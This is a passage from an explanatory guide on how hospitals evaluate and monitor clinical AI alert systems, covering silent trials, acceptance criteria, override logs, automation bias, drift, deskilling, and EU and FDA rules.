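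A silent trial can reveal faults that a test on past records misses. For example, a laboratory result may carry the time of the blood draw even though it reached the record two hours later, so a test on past records would give the system the result earlier than it would be available on the ward. The silent trial is also the last chance to see what happens to patients when no alert influences their care. The hospital should agree beforehand when somebody will disclose scores during the trial, for instance by sending the most extreme ones to a doctor, and mark those cases in the data.

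A pilot is mainly useful for finding misunderstandings and unmanageable workloads before wider deployment. It is usually too small to measure outcomes, and staff may behave better while a supervisor is watching.

Comparing patient outcomes before and after the system is introduced is the easiest way to estimate its effect, but anything else that changed at the same time could explain the result. Comparing hospitals that chose the system with hospitals that didn't has a similar weakness, because the two groups may differ in other ways. A stronger design is to randomize the order in which wards start using the system, so that wards with and without it can be compared over the same period.

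Rare outcomes need very large comparisons. If 2 in 1,000 patients have a cardiac arrest, a study needs about 176,000 admissions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of one-fifth, and more if patients on the same ward have similar outcomes. A single hospital will usually have to settle for an outcome it can measure in more patients, such as the time from deterioration to treatment.

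### What 300 cases without a severe error prove

When a test finds no severe errors, the 95% upper limit on their true rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases. For 300 cases the limit is about 1%, because at that rate the chance of seeing no severe errors is about 5% (0.99^300). In a hospital with 20,000 admissions a year, a 1% rate would mean 200 severe errors.

The 300 cases also have to be ones in which the error could have happened. If the severe error is a missed deterioration and 5% of patients deteriorate, only about 15 of 300 patients give the system a chance to make that error. Even if the system caught all 15, its true miss rate could still be as high as 18%. The hospital would need about 6,000 patients to observe 300 who deteriorate.

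### A one-page acceptance record

A hospital should set its limits before anyone sees the results, because people who want a system can usually find a reason to accept disappointing ones. In the example below, a hospital that uses System A from the earlier comparison considers replacing it with System B. As before, one miss counts as much as 20 false alarms. The first three results come from a silent trial with 10,000 patients and the last two from a pilot. A result meets its limit only if its whole 95% confidence interval lies within that limit.

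| Measure | Limit fixed in advance | Result (95% interval) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm per 1,000 patients, if staff answer every alert | Below 470 units, the total for System A | 295 (270 to 325) | Met |
| Calibration: observed events ÷ predicted events, at stated risks of 3% to 7% | 0.75 to 1.33 | 1.04 (0.85 to 1.26) | Met |
| Group differences: gap in the share of deteriorating patients missed | No more than 10 percentage points | 9 points (0 to 22) | Undecided |
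| Comprehension: staff who can say what the percentage refers to | At least 80% | 38 of 40, or 95% (83% to 99%) | Met |
| Reliance: alerts that staff answer | At least 75% | 320 of 480, or 67% (62% to 71%) | Not met |

The limit for reliance follows from the limit for harm. If staff answer a random share of B's alerts, the harm per 1,000 patients is 1,000 − 705 × that share. Harm falls to the limit of 470 when staff answer about 75% of the alerts. At the pilot's 67% it is 530, so B would do more harm than A, assuming that staff answer all of A's alerts.

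This hospital should not replace System A yet. It first needs to collect more data on the group with more misses, reduce the number of alerts or improve their timing, and then run another pilot. The page should also list the software version, the alert threshold, who agreed on the cost ratio, who can switch the system off, and the next review date.

The assessment tool by Natali and colleagues covers some of the same ground in six modules.

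| Module | What it checks | In the acceptance record? |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Whether performance holds up on different data | No |
| Data similarity | How closely new data resemble the training data | No |
| Calibration | Whether stated probabilities match observed frequencies | Yes |
| Utility | Whether the benefits outweigh the costs of errors | Yes, as harm |
| Data reliability | Whether the people who labelled the cases agree | No |
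| Human interaction | How the advice changes users' decisions | Partly, as reliance |

The tool has no separate module for group differences or comprehension. Robustness and similarity matter most when a hospital is choosing a product, because a silent trial later tests the product directly on local patients.

Data reliability is a more serious omission from the record. If reviewers can't agree on which patients deteriorated, the figures for harm and calibration mean little. Natali and colleagues consider labels unreliable for most purposes if their agreement score is below 0.67, and advise caution in sensitive uses if it is between 0.67 and 0.8. A hospital could add the agreement score as a sixth row.

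The similarity module's p-value needs careful interpretation. It is not the probability that two datasets come from the same distribution, although Natali and colleagues describe it that way. With 10,000 patients, the p-value can be tiny even when the difference between the datasets is too small to matter.

### What to log and how to read overrides

For each case, the log should contain the user's first judgment, the advice, whether the user opened it, the final decision, the outcome and the software version. If staff have no time to enter a first judgment for every patient, a random sample is enough.

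Suppose a log contains 200 cases. In 60, the user was wrong at first and the advice was right, and in 40 the user was right at first and the advice was wrong.

| | User switched | User kept the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right, user wrong (60) | 40 | 20 |
| Advice wrong, user right (40) | 12 | 28 |

Users overrode the advice in 48 of these 100 disagreements, and they were right in 28 of those cases and wrong in 20. The override rate alone doesn't show whether they should override more or less often, because it counts right and wrong overrides together.

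Natali and colleagues measure automation bias as a ratio of odds. Here the odds that wrong advice overturned a right answer are 12 to 188, and the odds that the user resisted wrong advice are 28 to 172. The ratio is 0.39, and a value below 1 counts as no automation bias. Yet wrong advice overturned 30% of the correct first answers it contradicted. If those 12 errors were missed deteriorations and the 40 corrections only prevented false alarms, the advice caused 240 units of harm and prevented 40. An evaluator should look at the counts and the harm as well as the ratio.

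If users override correct advice less often over time, but wrong advice as often as before, they have become better at judging it. If they override both less often, they are simply following the system more. Asking users for a brief reason when they override advice can also reveal facts that the patient's record should include, such as a grey complexion.

### Missing outcomes, drift and false alarms

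The log lacks some outcomes because the decision prevents them, as with defendants held in jail. Similarly, a tumour that no one biopsies has no laboratory diagnosis. Successful treatment also hides what would have happened without it. Suppose System B raises 240 alerts, 45 of them for patients who would deteriorate without help, and early treatment saves 30 of the 45. The records will show 15 deteriorations, so only 6% of the alerts will look right instead of 19%. A hospital that raised the threshold or retrained the model based on these records would weaken an alert that was working.

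The results of the silent trial are the best reference point here. Clinicians who haven't seen the system's advice can also review a sample of charts, including charts of patients without an alert. Patients whose alerts staff ignored show what happens without a response, but staff probably ignored those alerts because the patients looked well, so these patients aren't typical.

*Drift* is a change in performance over time. It can happen when the patients change, a laboratory switches equipment, doctors order tests for different reasons, or the vendor updates the software. The system can also cause drift by changing which patients get early treatment.

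A simple check is to compare predicted and observed events each month. If the system predicts 50, chance alone will usually produce between 36 and 64, so 60 events in one month is weak evidence of a problem. Six such months would give 360 events against a predicted 300, well above the upper limit of about 334 that chance would usually produce. Outcomes arrive slowly, so the hospital should also monitor the inputs. A sudden rise in missing blood pressure readings, for example, can reveal a fault within a day. Natali and colleagues call this kind of continuing oversight "technovigilance".

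Repeated false alarms change how staff behave even when the software stays the same. With B, 195 of every 240 alerts are false, so a nurse who skips one will usually see nothing bad happen. She may then respond more slowly or skip more alerts. As a result, a less sensitive alert such as A can end up safer than B. The log should therefore track response rates and response times by week, and how many alerts staff dismiss within seconds.

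### Loss of skill

Staff who use a system for years may get worse at working without it. In *Is AI ruining our skills?*, Lenharo (2026) cites a survey of US health workers in which 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* measured an actual loss of skill.

The study followed 19 endoscopists, who had each performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies, during the introduction of an AI tool that detects adenomas (benign growths that can become cancerous). *Artificial intelligence is there "falling asleep" the brain* (Williams, 2026) reports that they found an adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before the tool was introduced. Afterwards, the rate in colonoscopies without AI was about a fifth lower, at 22.4% (Huxiu, *AI时代，我们正在把判断外包*, 2026).

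The study was observational, so the tool may not have caused the fall. Patients who had a colonoscopy without AI in the later period may have been less likely to have adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. Even if the tool was the cause, the doctors may have grown used to its help and looked less carefully without it, rather than lost any ability. That would still harm patients, but a reminder might fix it faster than retraining would. Nineteen doctors are also too few to show how common the problem is.

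Some doctors expect technology to make the lost skills unnecessary. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen to twenty years later, he says, they no longer need to. His example fits cases where the new technology can also deal with its own failures, but it is less reassuring for a diagnostic system whose errors only a skilled person would notice.

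Patients can benefit overall even if unaided skill declines. If detection rose from 28% to 34% with an AI tool on but fell to 22% with it off, patients would gain overall as long as the tool was on in more than half of procedures. A hospital should still decide which skills staff need during an outage and test those regularly on cases with known answers. The first judgments in the log are an easier way to check these skills, although people may try less hard when they know that advice will follow.

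### Precaution and the cost of delay

The *precautionary principle* calls for protective action when a risk is serious but uncertain. The Rathenau Instituut's *The precautionary principle and clinical decision support systems in healthcare* applies it to these systems. The Dutch institute is concerned that they could dehumanize decisions, blur responsibility and discriminate unnoticed. It mentions a US algorithm that gave white patients priority over equally sick Black patients, because Black patients had used less care and therefore cost less.

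The institute gives three reasons why the size of these risks is uncertain. AI systems are complex and can behave unpredictably. Hospitals are also complex, and their protocols and working habits change. Finally, people disagree about what makes a decision good, since it should respect the patient's autonomy and dignity as well as take account of the data.

The Rathenau Instituut calls a ban, possibly a temporary one, "a logical consequence" of the principle. It also recommends the milder steps of building transparency into the design, involving users early, and agreeing, before a system is introduced, on what a good decision would be. The case for the milder steps is stronger, because a general ban would treat very different systems alike. The institute says the risks vary greatly, from those of software that helps a family doctor with referrals to those of software that advises on an outbreak.

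Banning or delaying a good system also harms the patients it would have helped. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that badly designed rules, whether too strict or too loose, could delay patients' access to useful tools. The Chamber represents device manufacturers, who have a financial interest in quick approval, but that doesn't affect whether the objection is correct.

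A hospital can compare the two harms. Suppose it has no alert, treats 1,000 patients a month and is considering a two-month silent trial. It estimates a 90% chance that System B would work as expected, reducing harm by 705 units a month, and a 10% chance that a hidden fault would add 1,000 units a month.

- Expected cost of the delay: 0.9 × 2 × 705 = 1,269 units
- Expected saving: 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 units for every month that the fault would otherwise have gone unnoticed

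If the silent trial would reliably find the fault, the trial is worth the delay only when the fault would otherwise go unnoticed for about 13 months or more. Good monitoring after introduction therefore weakens the case for a long delay. The case for delay is stronger when errors are irreversible or hard to detect, or when the system will start in many hospitals at once.

### What the law requires in late 2026

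Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, a provider must supply the system in a way that enables those people, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
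- disregard or override its output, or decide not to use it
- stop it safely

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include law enforcement and employment. For high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law, they apply from 2 August 2028. The National Law Review gives medical devices as an example.

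Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. A private hospital could therefore keep using an old, unchanged system that never has to meet Article 14.

The amendment also makes it easier to look for bias by extending a legal basis for processing sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to organizations that use AI. They can rely on it only where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and with safeguards. Providers of high-risk systems will still have to monitor them after release. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, the Commission must publish guidance with a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027.

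The AI Act's duty concerning automation bias is weak. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act, by focusing on providers, doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that awareness is hard to enforce. Awareness may not be enough either, since planted errors still misled the physicians in Pakistan after 20 hours of training on AI. Article 14 sets no limit on how often users may follow wrong advice, so a hospital needs to set one itself.

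US law takes a different approach and asks whether the software is a medical device at all. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the Food and Drug Administration issued on 29 January, explains when software for health professionals falls outside that definition. It must meet all four criteria:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests or patterns such as a continuous heart trace.
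2. It works with medical information about a patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations without replacing or directing the professional's judgment.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

Most ward alerts fail this test. The guidance classifies software as a device if it detects sepsis and raises an alarm, or if it looks for deterioration in hourly oxygen and heart rate readings. One reason is automation bias, which the FDA says increases in urgent situations because users have too little time to consider other information. The timescale can be decisive, since software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease from routine data can fall outside device requirements, while software that predicts an event within 24 hours must meet them.

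Software that gives one specific recommendation normally fails the FDA's third criterion, but the agency does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends a plain-language description of the method, the data and the validation results, and a warning when a patient's data are missing or unusual. This information would help an evaluator, but professionals may not review the reasons even when they can. In the skin experiment, written explanations made laypeople follow wrong advice more often.

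The guidance is not binding, and it covers only which software the FDA oversees as a device. If a product falls outside the definition of a device, the hospital's own tests may be the only independent check before patients are affected. Rules for generative AI are less settled. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to assess the risks of medical devices that use it and how to monitor them after release.
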